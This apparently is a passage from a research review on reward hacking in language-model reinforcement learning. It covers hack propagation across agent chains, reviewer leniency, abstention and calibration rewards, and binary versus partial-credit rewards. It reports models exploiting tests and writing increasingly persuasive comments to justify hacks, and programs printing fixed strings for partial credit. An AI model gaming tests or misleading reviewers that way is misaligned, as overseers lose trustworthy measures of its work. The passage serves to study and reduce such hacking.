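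Hu and colleagues also derive when hacks should multiply along a chain of agents, each learning from the passing submissions of the one before. Let x be the share of hacks among those submissions, k the number of examples an agent sees, θ the chance that it hacks after seeing exactly one hacked example, and u its chance of passing when it sees none. If x is small, an agent sees a hacked example with probability of about kx, so it produces a hack with probability kθx. Most passing submissions are still ordinary ones, produced with probability u. The share of hacks in the next round is therefore about

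x_next = (kθ/u) · x

Hacks spread if kθ/u is above 1 and die out if it is below 1, where k is the number of examples, θ is the chance of copying a hack, and u is the agent's pass rate. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, the factor is 1.25 for an agent that passes 40% of the time and 0.63 for one that passes 80% of the time. Hacks therefore spread more easily on hard problems, where few ordinary solutions pass and dilute them. In the experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacks became more common along such a chain, and the comments justifying them became more persuasive.

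Separate agents that reviewed the code blocked most hacks, but most of these reviewers let more through when they could see that a submission had passed the tests. The strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions, so using one as part of a reward would reduce false passes but add false fails.

### Why pass-fail grading rewards guessing

A model can gain reward by guessing even when the verifier makes no mistakes. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves this for any grader that gives either 0 or 1 and never gives 1 for abstaining. It also reviews influential benchmarks and discusses how common this kind of grading is.

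Changing the reward values can make abstaining worthwhile. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *a*, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the policy's chance of being right is above *a*. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Setting *a* too high could hold back training. With *a* = 0.2, a policy that solves a hard problem 5% of the time earns more by abstaining, and then it no longer produces the occasional right answers it could learn from.

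Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence instead. After each answer, it gives a number q between 0 and 1 for the chance that the answer is right. If r is the pass-fail result, the reward is

R = r − (q − r)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the error in a probability forecast. For an answer with a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

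p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the true chance that the answer is right, and it is then p². The policy therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. If p = 0.3, stating 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.09, while stating 1 gives 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

The pass-fail term is essential because a reward for accurate confidence alone would give full marks for a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero. The choice of forecast measure also matters, because not every measure can replace the Brier score. With a logarithmic score, an answer with an accurate stated confidence of 30% would earn 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with measures whose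 penalties have a suitable upper limit.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the paragraphs to make the answers uncertain.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
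| Pass-fail reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Pass-fail and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point. The calibration comparison is a little unfair to the pass-fail model, which was not trained to state its confidence. A separate classifier, trained to predict when that model was right, had an error of 0.07 on HotpotQA but 0.24 on the other datasets. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still high. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

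These experiments used questions and mathematics problems. A confidence score for patches could help a maintainer decide which ones to review closely, but it would have the same faults as the tests. A policy that has learned to exploit the tests would probably state a high chance of passing even when the patch is wrong.

### Are binary rewards easier to hack?

Developers turned to rule-based checks partly because policies over-optimise learned rewards, as in the collapse that Tao and colleagues saw with a reward model alone. This history is compatible with Xu and colleagues' claim that a binary reward is very easy to hack, because their claim concerns the number of reward values rather than the kind of check. Using a rule or a learned model affects which wrong answers are accepted, and the number of reward values affects how training responds to those answers. Learned models can give binary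 rewards too, as the judges that accepted blank answers did.

If the tests are the same, an all-or-nothing reward and a reward for the share of tests passed give full marks to the same patches, including any that exploit the tests. Partial credit adds ways to earn some reward without solving the task, as some programs have done by ignoring the problem and printing a fixed string. The binary reward is harder to exploit in that respect.

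A pass-fail reward can make a complete exploit more attractive on a hard task. For example, seven honest attempts at an issue might pass between 30% and 90% of the relevant tests, in steps of ten points, while one exploit passes them all, so only the exploit earns the reward.

| Attempt | GRPO advantage, all-or-nothing reward | GRPO advantage, share of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 2.65 | 1.53 |
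| Best honest attempt | −0.38 | 1.09 |
| Worst honest attempt | −0.38 | −1.53 |

With the all-or-nothing reward, only the exploit gains, and the update pushes the policy away from every honest attempt. With partial credit, the best honest attempt gains almost as much as the exploit. Partial credit might therefore delay hacking, though the earlier comparison of the two rewards found no statistically significant delay. If all seven honest attempts passed the same share of tests, dividing by the standard deviation would give the exploit 2.65 in both columns.

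Some evidence also favours binary rewards. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models to make fewer false statements. Another model compared each answer with web documents and gave a reward of 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. For the 8B model, this cut the rate of false claims in long answers by 39.3%, more than training with VeriScore, a continuous score based on checking claims one by one. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, fell by 1.4% with the binary reward and 22.8% with VeriScore. Chen and colleagues argue that a binary reward resists hacking because it gives no partial credit for changes of style.

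But the two rewards also used different checks. The binary reward checked the answer as a whole for contradictions, while VeriScore split the answer into claims and checked each one for support. The experiment therefore can't show whether the number of reward values caused the difference.

Chen and colleagues' results show that a binary reward needn't encourage guessing. Their reward gave "I don't know" a 1 because it contradicts no document. On short questions, the share of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, and the model was still about as accurate as before when it had to make its best guess. But the reward is easy to exploit, because a model that abstained every time would also have earned a reward of 1. To guard against this, they relied on a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the original model and stopped training early if performance on any general benchmark fell by more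 than 10%.

A controlled comparison would vary the check and the number of reward values separately. For software repair, two training runs could use the same thorough test suite, one with an all-or-nothing reward and the other with the share of tests passed as the reward. A second pair of runs could do the same with some tests removed from the suite. A third pair could use a learned judge, with its raw score as the reward in one run and a pass or fail at a fixed cut-off in the other.

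All the runs would need the same starting model, number of rollouts and advantage formula, and each would need to be repeated with several random seeds. The starting model's knowledge of possible exploits should also be the same across runs, since Hu and colleagues' models had learned about the weaknesses beforehand. A separate evaluation that no policy trains on, with people checking a sample of the patches, would measure real success. The researchers should compare false passes between policies with similar real success, because a policy that has learned little may not have learned to cheat yet.
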